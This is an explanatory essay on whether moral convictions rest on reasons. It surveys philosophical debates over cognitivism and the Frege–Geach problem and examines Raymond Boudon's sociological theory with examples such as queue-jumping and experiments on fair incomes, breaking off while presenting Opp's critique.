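# Do moral convictions rest on reasons as factual beliefs do? Cognitivism about morality and machine ethics

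## What does it mean to say that a moral judgment is a belief held for reasons?

Cognitivism about morality is the view that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false. On this view, someone who judges that torture is wrong believes something about torture in the same sense that a chemist believes something about salt. Philosophers have argued over cognitivism for about a century, mostly by asking what moral words mean and what state of mind a speaker expresses by using them. Sociologists and psychologists ask why people have the moral convictions they have, and whether reasons have much to do with it. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon argued that reasons cause moral convictions just as they cause convictions about facts. Both questions also arise in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act or advise. Anyone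 who wants a machine to have values for reasons needs some idea of what it means for a person to have them for reasons.

An engineer says "this bridge will hold", a mathematician says "there are infinitely many primes", and Mary, at a bus stop, says "it is wrong to jump the queue". The first two judgments express descriptive beliefs, which are beliefs about how things are, whether in everyday life, science or mathematics. Mary's judgment expresses a normative belief, which is a belief about what is good, right, fair or required. If she holds it firmly, it is a moral conviction.

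All three can give reasons. The engineer cites the strength of the steel, the expected load and the last inspection, and a heavy enough lorry could prove her wrong. The mathematician has Euclid's proof that no finite list of primes is complete. If you multiply the primes on any such list together and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of them, so any prime that divides it is missing from the list. Mary points out that the other people have been waiting, that the man who pushes in saves time only by taking it from them, and that he would object if somebody did the same to him. These are recognisably reasons, but it is much less clear what could prove her judgment wrong, as the lorry could the engineer's, or establish it, as the proof does the mathematician's.

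Everyday speech still treats the three alike. People assert that queue-jumping is wrong, doubt it, argue about it, change their minds about it and think that those who disagree are mistaken. They also say that Mary believes it. Cognitivists and their opponents disagree about whether her judgment is a belief in the strict sense.

### Reasons that cause a belief and reasons that justify it

"Her reason for believing it" can mean what led her to the belief or what counts in its favour. Suppose three people believe that a bridge will hold. Anna believes it because she read the inspection report, which both causes her belief and justifies it. Ben believes it because his horoscope predicted a safe journey, which causes his belief but does not justify it. Carla read and understood the report too, but she believes the bridge will hold because her brother built it and she cannot bear to think badly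 of his work. The report gives her an excellent reason for her belief, but it is not why she believes. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, contrasts having reasons for believing with believing for reasons, and Carla has only the former.

Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, they generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, though that alone is not enough (Ben's belief is based on a reason too). Most of them analyse the relation as some kind of causation, but not every cause of a belief is a reason for which someone holds it. Alvin Plantinga imagines a man who is so startled to see Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia is among the causes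 of his belief that his leg hurts, but nobody would call it his reason for thinking so. In 2020, Ru Ye proposed that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes the reason to support it. By that test, a slap at the age of five may well be a cause of Mary's conviction about queues without being a reason for which she holds it.

A harder case comes from Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the evidence points to him for the first seven. Everyone, including the lawyer, badly wants to believe that one person committed all eight. The lawyer has absolute faith in the cards, so he consults them and concludes that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a long, difficult argument that shows this, and he recognises that it works. But the argument could never have overcome his wish to believe the opposite; only the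 cards could. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because the lawyer's belief was based solely on the cards. Marshall Swain took a position between them, on which a reason also counts if it would have caused the belief had the belief's actual causes been absent.

The lawyer's situation is common in morality, because many moral convictions form in childhood, before people can follow arguments for them. If Goldman is right, an argument that an adult learns later and merely approves of does not make her conviction any more justified. But on Paul Moser's account, a belief can rest on a reason learned later if that reason now sustains it, roughly as a rope holds up a hanging plant. A student may believe that there are infinitely many primes because a teacher told her so, and years later believe it because of Euclid's proof.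 Mary's conviction could come to rest on new reasons in the same way, and one test of whether it has is whether she would give it up if she found that those reasons were bad.

### Three claims that come apart

Cognitivism is the claim that moral judgments are beliefs. It leaves open where those judgments come from and whether any of them is justified. The causal claim is that people hold their moral convictions because of the reasons they see for them. The justification claim is that such reasons can justify a conviction, not just explain why someone holds it. Writers often treat these three claims as one, but a person can consistently accept one and reject another.

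An anthropologist might be a cognitivist and deny the causal claim. She thinks Mary has a genuine belief about queues, which is true or false, but holds it only because she grew up in a country where people queue. A sceptic might accept the causal claim and deny the justification claim. He grants that people reason sincerely and even carefully about right and wrong, but compares this to astrology, whose practitioners calculated carefully from premises that supported nothing. A psychologist might do the reverse. She thinks people judge by gut feeling and look for arguments afterwards, so the causal claim is mostly false. But she also thinks some of those arguments are good, and that a person who came to rely on them would have a justified conviction. In her view, most people relate to their moral arguments as Carla does to the inspection report.

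Someone can accept the causal claim without being a cognitivist, because attitudes can have reasons too. A man who is afraid of a bridge because he has heard that it is cracked stops being afraid when he learns that the crack was in a different bridge. If moral judgments were attitudes of disapproval, they might respond to reasons in the same way. So evidence that people reason their way to moral convictions would not by itself establish cognitivism, and refuting cognitivism would not show that moral convictions are unreasoned. Boudon called his own theory "cognitivist", but he meant something close to the causal claim, which is broader than what philosophers mean by the word.

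### Noncognitivism from Ayer to Gibbard

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, noncognitivists typically deny both that moral sentences can be true or false in a substantial sense and that they express beliefs. They think moral sentences express something closer to desire, approval or disapproval, though they disagree about exactly what.

A. J. Ayer gave the best-known early version, emotivism, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer held that if I tell someone he acted wrongly in stealing that money, I state only that he stole it. In a passage quoted in a Harvard University lecture handout (2025), he writes, "I am simply evincing my moral disapproval of it". I could have done the same by stating the theft in a peculiar tone of horror. The general claim "Stealing money is wrong" mentions no particular theft, so on Ayer's view it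 states nothing. In a passage reproduced in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he compares it to writing "Stealing money!!" with exclamation marks of a suitably disapproving shape. On this view, Mary at the bus stop would be saying something like "Jumping the queue!!".

Ayer had a motive for emotivism that came from outside ethics. As a logical positivist, he thought that a sentence has factual meaning only if experience can bear on its truth. "This bridge will hold" passes that test. "There are infinitely many primes" is exempt, because positivists took mathematics to be true by virtue of meaning alone. "It is wrong to jump the queue" fails the test yet seems meaningful, so moral language looked like a counterexample to positivism. Emotivism removed the problem by treating moral sentences as expressions of feeling rather than statements of fact.

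Ayer's view differs from subjectivism, with which it is easily confused, because subjectivists take Mary's sentence to report that she disapproves. One of the Gifford Lectures, a long-running Scottish series, describes a progression from Hume, for whom a moral judgment reported how people in general feel, to Edvard Westermarck, for whom it reported how the speaker feels, and then to the emotivists, for whom it expresses the feeling without reporting anything. Similarly, someone who says she dislikes a play makes a claim that is false if she secretly enjoyed it, whereas booing the play makes no claim that could be false. Subjectivism is a form of cognitivism because it treats moral judgments as beliefs about somebody's attitudes.

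Charles Stevenson, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, gave reasons a larger role in emotivism. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, and thought that moral quarrels involve both. Suppose Mary condemns the man who pushed in and her neighbour defends him. They may disagree about the fact of whether he was ill, and Mary may stop disapproving once they learn that he was. If she still disapproves, they disagree only in attitude, and there is no further fact to discover. On a view like this, reasons influence attitudes by changing beliefs.

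Rudolf Carnap took "Killing is evil" to mean "Do not kill", and concluded that there could be no moral knowledge and no moral error. R. M. Hare agreed that moral judgments are prescriptions, but thought they could still be criticized rationally. He argued that moral prescriptions are universal, so anyone who calls an action wrong is committed to calling every relevantly similar action wrong, including their own. If Mary condemns the man and then slips in ahead of others when she is late, in circumstances no different from his, Hare can show that she is inconsistent without treating her judgment as a belief.

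Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard went further in the same direction. Philosophers now usually call such theories expressivist, and van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, stresses that contemporary expressivists developed emotivism rather than repudiating it. Blackburn's project, which he calls quasi-realism, aims to show that people are entitled to talk as if moral judgments were true or false, to argue about them and to call each other mistaken, even though moral judgments do not represent moral facts. Gibbard offered a more detailed psychology. In 1990 he proposed that to call an action rational is roughly to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. On his account, an action is blameworthy if it would be rational for the agent to feel guilty about it and for others to resent him. It is wrong if it breaches standards whose deliberate or careless violation would be blameworthy. So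 when Mary calls queue-jumping wrong, she ultimately expresses her acceptance of norms for guilt and resentment. In 2003 Gibbard replaced the acceptance of norms with something more like planning what to do.

Noncognitivism is attractive for several reasons. G. E. Moore pointed out that even after an action has been fully described in non-moral terms, a competent speaker can still ask whether it is wrong. Mary's neighbour may agree that the man took time from people who had waited and still ask, "but was it wrong?" Moore inferred that moral properties are a special kind of property. Noncognitivists reply that the question stays open because "wrong" does not stand for a property at all, an answer that has the advantage of adding nothing mysterious to the world. However, Moore's argument is weaker than it looked in 1903. People could once ask whether water is H2O without being confused about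 the words, even though water is H2O. The argument suggests that "wrong" differs in meaning from any non-moral description, but it does not show that "wrong" describes nothing. Noncognitivists also argue that moral judgments move people to act and that beliefs alone cannot.

### Beliefs that are all false, and beliefs some of which are true

A philosopher can share the noncognitivists' doubts about moral facts and still be a cognitivist. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977), took moral judgments to be claims about objective values and argued that no such values exist. On this error theory, Mary does have a belief about queue-jumping, but it is false, in the way that an atheist thinks sincere statements about God's wishes are false. However, "Jumping the queue is not wrong" is true on Mackie's view if it only denies that the act has the property of wrongness. He must reject judgments that attribute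 a moral property to something, including the judgment that queue-jumping is morally fine.

Error theory is compatible with the causal claim, since people can reason their way into a false belief. It is harder to reconcile with the justification claim. A false belief can be justified, as when an engineer trusts gauges that a saboteur has secretly altered. But someone convinced by Mackie can no longer regard her own reasons as pointing to the truth about queues, just as the engineer can no longer trust the gauges once she knows about the sabotage.

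Moral realism holds that some moral judgments are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Every realist is a cognitivist, but error theorists and subjectivists are cognitivists without being realists. An argument that moral judgments are beliefs therefore does not show that any of them are true.

### The Frege–Geach problem

The best-known argument for cognitivism is an objection to noncognitivism, based on sentences that contain moral claims nobody is asserting. Peter Geach and John Searle raised it independently in the 1960s. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, explains that the
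problem's name comes from Geach's appeal to the logician Gottlob Frege, who had distinguished the content of a sentence from the force with which a speaker puts it forward. "This bridge will hold" has the same content when an engineer asserts it, when a nervous driver asks whether it is so, and in "if this bridge will hold, the lorry can cross", where nobody claims that it will.

Now consider a small moral argument, a variant of one that Geach made about tormenting a cat:

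1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. Its form is modus ponens (P; if P, then Q; so Q), which is valid only when P means the same thing in both premises. "He is at the bank; if he is at the bank, his feet are wet; so his feet are wet" is invalid if "bank" means a place that lends money in the first premise and the side of a river in the second.

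Cognitivists have no difficulty here, because they hold that "lying is wrong" has the same content in both premises. The speaker asserts that content in the first premise and only supposes it in the second. Emotivists hold that the words in the first premise get their meaning from expressing disapproval of lying. But a liar with no objection to lying can accept the second premise, because he thinks getting someone else to do a thing is no better than doing it. He expresses no disapproval of lying when he states that premise. So if disapproval is the whole meaning of "lying is wrong", the meaning changes between the premises, and the argument should be as bad as the one about the banks.

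Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, compares Ayer's "wrong" to "dammit". People can shout "Dammit, lying!", but "If dammit, lying!, then dammit, getting your little brother to lie!" is not a sentence. The philosopher Oliver Hallich describes the task as holding three propositions together: the moral word in the argument is evaluative, the phrase has the same meaning in both premises, and the argument is valid. The problem also arises without "if", since people don't express disapproval of lying when they say that it is not wrong, or ask or wonder whether it is. *The Frege Geach Problem*, a chapter in a Routledge handbook, treats failure to explain such uses as a damning objection to expressivism.

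Blackburn replied in 1984 that the conditional expresses an attitude towards attitudes. Anyone who sincerely asserts the second premise approves of a pattern in which people who disapprove of lying also disapprove of getting their brothers to lie. If he disapproves of lying, as the first premise says, but doesn't disapprove of getting his brother to lie, he fails to follow a pattern he himself approves of. Blackburn calls this a "fractured sensibility". Critics objected that Blackburn had explained only a failure to live up to one's own attitudes and had treated it as a contradiction. A man who approves of generosity but is stingy has the same failing without contradicting himself, whereas someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion does contradict himself.

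Gibbard's account gets closer. He represents a normative judgment by the combinations it rules out, each consisting of a way the world might be and a complete system of norms. "Lying is wrong" rules out every combination whose norms fail to forbid lying. The conditional premise rules out those whose norms forbid lying but allow getting one's brother to lie. In every remaining combination, the norms forbid getting one's brother to lie, so the conclusion rules out nothing further. Logicians treat valid arguments about bridges the same way, but with possible worlds alone, and Gibbard adds norms. Other philosophers have tried a hybrid theory, on which "lying is wrong" attributes some ordinary property to lying and also expresses disapproval of that property, so that the property can explain why moral arguments are valid. On some versions, though, the property varies with the speaker's attitudes,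 which makes it hard to say what Mary communicates to a neighbour who does not share hers.

A harder problem arose with the simplest complex sentences, those containing "not". Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation and the Frege-Geach Problem*, observed that accepting the negation of a sentence is easily confused with merely refusing to accept the sentence. If thinking something wrong is disapproving of it, we can compare Mary's possible states of mind with the available attitudes.

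| What Mary thinks | Attitude |
|---|---|
| Mary thinks that jumping the queue is wrong | She disapproves of jumping the queue |
| Mary does not think that jumping the queue is wrong | She does not disapprove of jumping the queue |
| Mary thinks that not jumping the queue is wrong | She disapproves of not jumping the queue |
| Mary thinks that jumping the queue is not wrong | None of the above |

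The word "not" can go in three places in "Mary thinks that jumping the queue is wrong", but in only two in "Mary disapproves of jumping the queue". Neither negation of the second sentence means that Mary thinks queue-jumping is all right. Saying that she doesn't disapprove of it is not enough, because that is also true of someone who has never considered queues, and saying that she disapproves of waiting one's turn is far too strong.

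An expressivist can say that "not wrong" expresses a further attitude, tolerance, but she must then explain why nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's book *Being For* sets out his distinction between two kinds of inconsistency. Believing that the bridge will hold is inconsistent with believing that it will not, because the two beliefs are the same attitude towards contradictory contents. Tolerance and disapproval would be different attitudes towards the same content, and the expressivist would simply be assuming that they are inconsistent. Schroeder's solution is to build more structure into the attitude. Mary is *for blaming* people who jump the queue; someone who thinks it is not wrong is *for not blaming* them. This restores the missing place for "not", and the two attitudes are now inconsistent in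 the same way as the beliefs about the bridge. The proposal works for purely normative language. It is a further question whether it extends to mixed sentences such as "either the bridge will hold or it was wrong to open it", which seem to express neither a plain belief nor a plain attitude.

*Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* argues that expressivism is not to blame for the problem. It traces the problem to the words "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", which contain a hidden "all" or "some". Roughly, an act is forbidden if all acceptable courses of action leave it out, and permitted if some include it, so a "not" can come before or after the "all" or "some". In certain contexts "good" has no such structure, and the paper argues that the problem does not arise there.

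Even a complete logic of attitudes might not be enough, because reasoning is more than avoiding inconsistency. Cian Dorr made this point in 2002 with arguments that have a moral premise and a factual conclusion. Suppose Mary accepts that if queue-jumping is wrong, her scrupulous friend Nadia will be at the back of the line. Mary then comes to think queue-jumping is wrong, and infers that Nadia is at the back. For a cognitivist, this is an ordinary inference from two beliefs. But if Mary's moral judgment is only a change of attitude, she has inferred where Nadia is standing from a change in how she feels, which looks like wishful thinking. Some expressivists reply that whatever solves the Frege–Geach problem will solve this one too. This objection bears most directly on reasons, because it concerns how a moral judgment could be evidence for anything.

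Cognitivism has the simpler account of moral argument. That counts for a good deal, since people argue about morality every day, but it falls well short of proof. A quasi-realist who answered every objection could say that it is true that lying is wrong, using "true" in the thin sense in which calling a sentence true just affirms it. She could also say that Mary believes lying is wrong, and believes it for good reasons. Some philosophers conclude that nothing would then separate her from the cognitivist. Jamie Dreier argues that they would still differ in what they use to explain what. A realist explains moral thought and talk by moral properties, while the quasi-realist explains talk of moral properties by the attitudes of the people who talk. Whoever is right, little in the causal claim would have to change.

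### What professional philosophers think

In October 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. It is the most recent survey listed by PhilPapers, the online archive behind it. On moral judgment, 69.3% accepted or leaned toward cognitivism and 20.7% toward noncognitivism. On meta-ethics, 62.1% favoured moral realism and 26.1% anti-realism. The sample consisted of philosophers who publish in English or teach in English-speaking countries, and four in five placed themselves in the analytic tradition, where these debates took place. A more detailed question, which fewer respondents answered, drew 10.6% for expressivism and 5.3% for error theory, Mackie's view that moral judgments are beliefs but are not true. Among philosophers who took part in both 2009 and 2020, the survey's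 measure of change shows a swing of 4.2 points toward noncognitivism.

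## How could reasons cause moral feelings?

Boudon came to study morality through his work on false beliefs. His doctoral research tried to explain why a growing share of legal cases never reached a court. In *Why I became a sociologist*, Boudon (2009) recalls that this work convinced him that sociologists should explain large social patterns by what individuals do, and what individuals do by their reasons and motives. He later asked why people believe things that are false. He thought that they usually have reasons, whereas many anthropologists and sociologists thought that people absorb superstitions in childhood because everyone around them accepts them. For example, a tribe that dances for rain in the season when rain is likely will often see rain follow the dance. Someone who knows nothing of the laws of energy has no reason to find making rain by a ritual stranger than making fire.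 Scientists have also trusted spurious correlations, and for a long time they believed that stress causes stomach ulcers.

Boudon extended this account to normative beliefs. If ordinary thinking can lead a tribe to a false belief about rain without any hidden social or psychological force, it might also lead people to believe that a wage is unfair or a punishment cruel.

### Weber's axiological rationality

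Boudon credits the idea to the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished four kinds of action in the opening pages of *Economy and Society*. People may act from instrumental rationality (choosing means to an end), axiological rationality (which concerns values), tradition or emotion. On the usual reading, an action is axiologically rational if it fits the agent's values, while the values themselves have no rational basis. Weber encouraged this reading in a 1919 lecture by describing competing values as gods at war. Some commentators have dismissed the notion of axiological rationality altogether, and Steven Lukes called it meaningless.

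Boudon (1999), in *La « rationalité axiologique »*, replies that Weber wrote of rationality, not of conformity, and ranked this kind of rationality equal to the instrumental kind. Boudon also appeals to Weber's method. Weber explained what people do and believe by what it means to them, and Boudon takes this to imply that their reasons are the causes. For instance, Weber asked why the cult of Mithras attracted Roman officials and soldiers. It had ranks of initiates and a divine order subject to impersonal rules, which matched what these men already believed about how a state should run. It would be odd for Weber to find reasons behind religious beliefs and none behind values. Boudon doesn't insist that he has read Weber correctly, though. He calls that question secondary and sums up his own theory in four propositions:

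1. People come to hold normative beliefs by processes analogous to those by which they come to hold descriptive beliefs.
2. People believe that something is true if they have strong reasons to believe it.
3. In the same way, people believe that something is good or just if they have strong reasons to judge it so.
4. They must see these reasons as having objective value.

The fourth proposition separates convictions from tastes. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can explain what they like about it without thinking that tea drinkers are mistaken. But Mary thinks that anyone who considered the matter fairly would agree that the man at the bus stop should not have pushed in.

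An edited Japanese translation of a paper by Boudon and Betton, which also draws on later versions of the paper, defines axiological rationality more exactly. It is rational to accept a normative conclusion if it follows from statements that are each acceptable and consistent with one another, and if no equally strong set of statements leads to a different conclusion. At least one of the statements must be normative, because facts alone don't settle what ought to be. For example, "Traffic lights are a good thing" follows from the fact that traffic flows better with them and the judgment that congestion is bad. This argument is instrumental because it recommends a means to an end. Boudon's distinctive claim is that people also hold values for non-instrumental reasons.

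The four propositions amount to the causal claim. They do not include the justification claim, because a person can mistake an invalid reason for an objectively valid one, as the rain dancers do. Boudon thought many moral convictions do rest on valid reasons, but he needs a further argument for that.

Few people go through an argument before they become indignant, and Boudon does not suppose that they do. In the abstract of the original English paper, *Explaining the Feelings of Justice*, Boudon and Betton (1999) allow that a person may not explicitly perceive the reasons behind a moral feeling. They later called such reasons "metaconscious" and compared them to those that Socrates draws out by questioning people in Plato's dialogues. A native speaker of English similarly hears at once that "the dog big barked" is wrong, but may need a minute to find the rule. The comparison with grammar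 helps to reconcile implicit reasons with the fourth proposition, since it is otherwise hard to see how someone could regard a reason as valid without noticing it. Implicit reasons make the theory more realistic but harder to test, because someone asked why she is indignant may be uncovering her reason or inventing one.

### Why should a miner earn more than a soldier?

Boudon's favourite example comes from Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. Smith asked why people in eighteenth-century Britain took it as self-evident that miners should earn more than soldiers. Boudon's reconstruction of the answer starts from the principle that pay rewards a contribution and that equal contributions deserve equal rewards. The value of a contribution depends on things like the training it takes and the risk it carries. Miners and soldiers take a similar time to train, and both risk dying at work.

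However, the public honours a soldier's death in battle as a sacrifice because he protects the nation's existence, while it sees a miner's death as an accident of economic work, which brings no honours. The soldier therefore receives part of his reward in prestige. If the two deserve equal rewards overall, the miner must receive more money.

This argument does not rely on what would happen if miners earned less. They might strike, but fear of a strike is not why people think miners deserve more. The argument does not depend on anyone's interests either, because people with no miners or soldiers among their relatives and friends could accept it. Boudon and Betton call such a person the impartial spectator, which is Smith's own term. They also point out that the conclusion depends on its premises. If miners directed robots from the surface, they would no longer risk their lives and might need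 longer training, so the argument would have to change.

Smith's argument is good, but that does not show that his contemporaries had it in mind. Boudon and Betton concede that someone could instead say that soldiers deserve extra money because they live apart from their families, and that nobody can now check which reasons people had. They prefer Smith's reasons because anyone could accept each of them, which would explain why so many people agreed. But this is evidence only that the argument could have produced the consensus.

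### Theft, voting and reasons that do not concern consequences

Boudon rejects theories in which nature or culture instils moral feelings without reasons. He has more sympathy for theories that accept reasons but trace them all to consequences or interests. In the tradition from Jeremy Bentham to modern rational choice theory, people call a thing good if it serves their interests. Marx took these to be class interests, and Nietzsche took them to be psychological. Functionalists in sociology hold that people approve of whatever keeps a group they value working. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that children condemn cheating at marbles because it spoils a game they enjoy.

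Boudon thinks such theories explain a great deal, but not everything. Functionalism can explain why club members accept rules about who may join, since unsuitable members would harm the club. It does not explain why people are shocked when a sect refuses to let its members leave. Keeping unwilling members may well harm the sect, but nobody condemns the practice for that reason.

Boudon's main example is theft. In the eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville pointed out, as a provocation, that theft harms its victims but gives work to locksmiths and lawyers. Boudon adds that it also benefits insurers, and poor people who buy stolen electronics cheaply. He concludes that theft has mixed consequences, so people's certainty that it is wrong must come from something else. A witness to a theft that does not concern him feels indignation rather than fear, and feels it more strongly if the victim is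 weak, even when the loss is small. This counts against some economists' suggestion that people condemn theft because they fear for their own property. On Boudon's account, people believe that social life depends on rewards matching contributions, and the witness condemns the thief for rewarding himself illegitimately at someone else's expense.

Boudon underestimates the economic harm of theft. The locksmith's work is a cost of theft, because without thieves he could have spent the time making something people wanted for its own sake. Someone who explains the condemnation of theft by its consequences can also say that a general rule against theft lets people plan their lives, and that people get angry at small thefts because they have adopted the rule. Boudon's argument works better as a claim about psychology. People who see someone steal a stranger's purse do not seem to be estimating the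 theft's effects on the economy, and Boudon thinks they would still condemn theft in a society where it had become too rare to fear.

Voting raises a similar problem. One vote has almost no chance of changing the result of a national election, so someone who wanted only to affect the outcome would have little reason to vote, yet millions of people do. John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed in 1974 that voting is like cheap insurance, which people buy to avoid the terrible regret of staying home when their vote would have decided the election. Boudon replies that the risk of this is practically nil, and that people vote even when they see little difference between the candidates. Another proposal is that people vote because abstaining would damage their reputation. But if everyone knew that voting was pointless, it is hard to see why anyone would think less of an abstainer. Boudon can instead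 explain voting by people's beliefs about good government and a citizen's part in it, which give them a reason to vote that does not depend on deciding the result.

In these arguments Boudon often fails to distinguish consequences for oneself from consequences for anyone. He imagines a law-abiding man who passionately opposes the death penalty though he will never face a court. The man's own interests cannot explain his opposition, but he may be thinking of a consequence for others, the execution of innocent people. Boudon also argues that medicine, by reducing infant mortality, contributed to population growth and so to poverty in developing countries, yet nobody would want to undo it. He concludes that respect for life matters more than consequences. But the children's survival is itself a consequence, and many people would say it is the most important one. Both examples are evidence against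 the view that moral conviction comes from self-interest. To show that people have reasons that do not concern consequences, Boudon needs cases in which the harm is negligible, or in which it stays the same while the moral judgment changes.

### The man who jumps the queue

Boudon's example of a queue-jumper comes closer to supporting his claim. People are likely to rebuke the man even if he causes them little or no inconvenience. Boudon adds that irritation tends to grow with the length of the queue, while the marginal inconvenience to each person tends to shrink. If people were angry about the inconvenience, their anger should shrink too. Boudon thinks they are angry because the man takes an unjustified advantage.

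Arithmetic helps show how strong this argument is. Suppose each customer at a ticket office takes two minutes to serve, and a man who should join the back of the queue goes straight to the front.

| | 5 people waiting | 50 people waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wait for each person | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Increase in the last person's total time | 20% (from 10 to 12 minutes) | 2% (from 100 to 102 minutes) |
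| Extra wait for everyone, added together | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Time the man saves | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |

In the longer queue, the man delays each person by the same number of minutes, which is a smaller share of the time they would wait anyway. A theory that people react to their own loss therefore does not predict more anger there. Boudon's theory does, because the man's unearned advantage has grown from 10 minutes to 100.

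However, a theory based on total harm makes the same prediction, because the total delay has also grown from 10 minutes to 100. In this simple case, the time the man gains always equals the total time the others lose. The link between anger and the length of the queue is therefore evidence against self-interest, but it cannot distinguish Boudon's theory from one based on total harm. Boudon also presents this link as an everyday observation and cites no measurements of it.

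Other variations would distinguish between the two theories. If a bus has seats for everyone and leaves at a fixed time, a man who pushes in harms nobody, but Boudon expects people to object anyway. Or suppose that the clerk calls forward a woman who is about to give birth. She delays everyone by the same two minutes, but people would probably be less angry with her because they would see a reason for her to go first. The greater benefit of letting her through could also explain this, but that explanation is less plausible for a man who merely returns to a place that a friend has kept for him.

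### Strong feelings about small things

In *White Collar*, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills described women doing identical work in a large office, with the same space and furniture. They quarrelled violently over things that an outsider would consider trivial, such as whose desk was nearer the light. Boudon thinks their anger makes sense given how the office works, and need not be put down to touchiness or resentment. The women contribute equally, so they expect equal treatment, and because everything else is the same, even a small privilege is conspicuous. He compares them with train passengers who want the same window seat. The passengers are together by chance and have no shared task, so the one who misses the seat is merely annoyed. He would be indignant if he had reserved the seat and found a stranger in it.

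Boudon accepts that a sense of injustice is a feeling, and he says that nothing is harder to bear than injustice. But he thinks the feeling rests on reasons and grows stronger as they seem more solid. The passenger with a reservation wants the same seat and loses the same view as he did without one, but he is angry and not just disappointed because the stranger has ignored his claim to the seat. Boudon and Betton add that a person who feels that something is unfair expects other people to feel the same, which she would not expect of her dislike of a colour. A reason that anyone could accept would explain this expectation.

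Strong reasons cannot be enough to produce strong feelings, though. The proof that there are infinitely many primes is conclusive, yet most people who follow it feel no strong emotion. To become angry, Mills's office workers must also care about being treated as equals. Their reasons do not explain why they care about that, but can explain why they are angry about this desk, and why they would probably calm down if they learned that the woman beside the window had poor eyesight.

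### Two experiments on fair incomes

Boudon and Betton also apply the theory to two experiments on how people think income should be distributed. In the first, which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer reported in 1992, participants chose among distributions of income in an imaginary society. Each choice matched one of four principles:

- make the average income as high as possible, as the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory recommends;
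- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is the "difference principle" of the philosopher John Rawls;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing a minimum income;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the spread of incomes.

Rawls had argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. To imitate this, the experimenters randomly assigned participants to an income class after they had chosen a principle, and paid them in proportion to that class's income. Of the 81 groups, made up of Americans and Poles, 77.8% chose the guaranteed minimum, 12.3% the highest average and 8.64% the limited spread. Only one group (1.23%) chose Rawls's principle. The order was almost the same in both countries.

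Boudon and Betton explain the result by what the participants knew. In their view, most people accept unequal incomes if the differences reflect what people contribute. The participants did not know how the incomes had arisen, so they could not judge whether the differences were deserved, and forcing incomes closer together might have done damage. They could still see that a higher average was desirable and that people need protection from severe hardship, so they had the best reasons to choose a high average with a guaranteed minimum.

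If this is right, people who know where the inequality comes from should choose differently. Gregory Mitchell and colleagues supplied that information in the second experiment, published in 1993. They described societies in which income depended on merit to a high, medium or low degree, and asked participants which economic policy was fairest. The options included the first three principles above and, in place of the limit on spread, a policy of making incomes as equal as possible. They encouraged participants not to imagine themselves in any particular income class, and nobody's earnings depended on the answer. When merit largely determined income, most people again favoured a high average with a guaranteed minimum. When merit mattered less, most favoured Rawls's principle. Hardly anyone chose equality, which came with a lower average income.

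These results are some of the best evidence for Boudon's theory. A fixed preference for guaranteed minimums could explain the first result, but it does not easily explain the second, in which the preferred principle changed with the facts about how people had earned their money. The results also support Boudon and Betton's claim that no simple criterion of fairness fits every situation, since people find Rawls's principle fair when inequality is arbitrary but unfair when it is earned.

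However, Boudon and Betton worked out the reasons after they knew both results, so they did not predict either one. Self-interest could explain the first experiment more simply, because participants had their own money at stake and a guaranteed minimum protected them from a bad draw. Self-interest does not explain the second experiment, but even there, many of the reasons that Boudon and Betton attribute to the participants concern consequences, such as hardship and weakened incentives to work. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that moral judgments depend on reasons than to the claim that those reasons go beyond consequences.

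### Opp's critique

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp thinks that Boudon's theory does not specify well enough which reasons matter. In *The Explanation of Everything*, Opp (2014) imagines Swiss tennis fans who believe that Roger Federer will win Wimbledon. They also believe that he is among the top five players, that he is the best on grass, that he is married and that unemployment is lower in Switzerland than in Britain. Anyone can guess that the first two beliefs support their confidence and the last two do not, but Opp finds no general rule in Boudon's theory for selecting the relevant beliefs. An investigator can therefore look through a person's beliefs, pick something suitable and call it the cause of a conviction. If she finds nothing, she can say that she has not looked hard enough. Asking people does not solve the problem, because they may rationalise, and Boudon himself says that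 they are often unaware of their reasons.

The theory becomes even less definite when Boudon accepts that beliefs can have causes other than reasons, such as passions. Othello, for example, has evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but he finds it convincing only because he is jealous. Opp complains that Boudon gives no rule for when such causes operate or how they combine with reasons. Boudon advises looking for reasons first and turning to other causes when necessary. Opp considers this a general orientation for research, and by now a truism.

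Opp's second objection is that Boudon relies on the utility theory he claims to reject. Opp thinks Boudon refutes only a narrow version of rational choice theory, in which people pursue selfish ends with accurate information. In the wide version, people may care about anything, including moral norms, and do what seems best to them. This version is enough to explain the quarrel in Mills's office, because the workers have a norm of equal treatment and would be better off by their own standards if the privilege disappeared.

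To apply this approach to beliefs, Opp borrows value expectancy theory from social psychology. For each consequence of holding a belief, one multiplies the probability that the person gives it by the value that the person attaches to it. The sum is the belief's subjective expected utility:

SEU = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …

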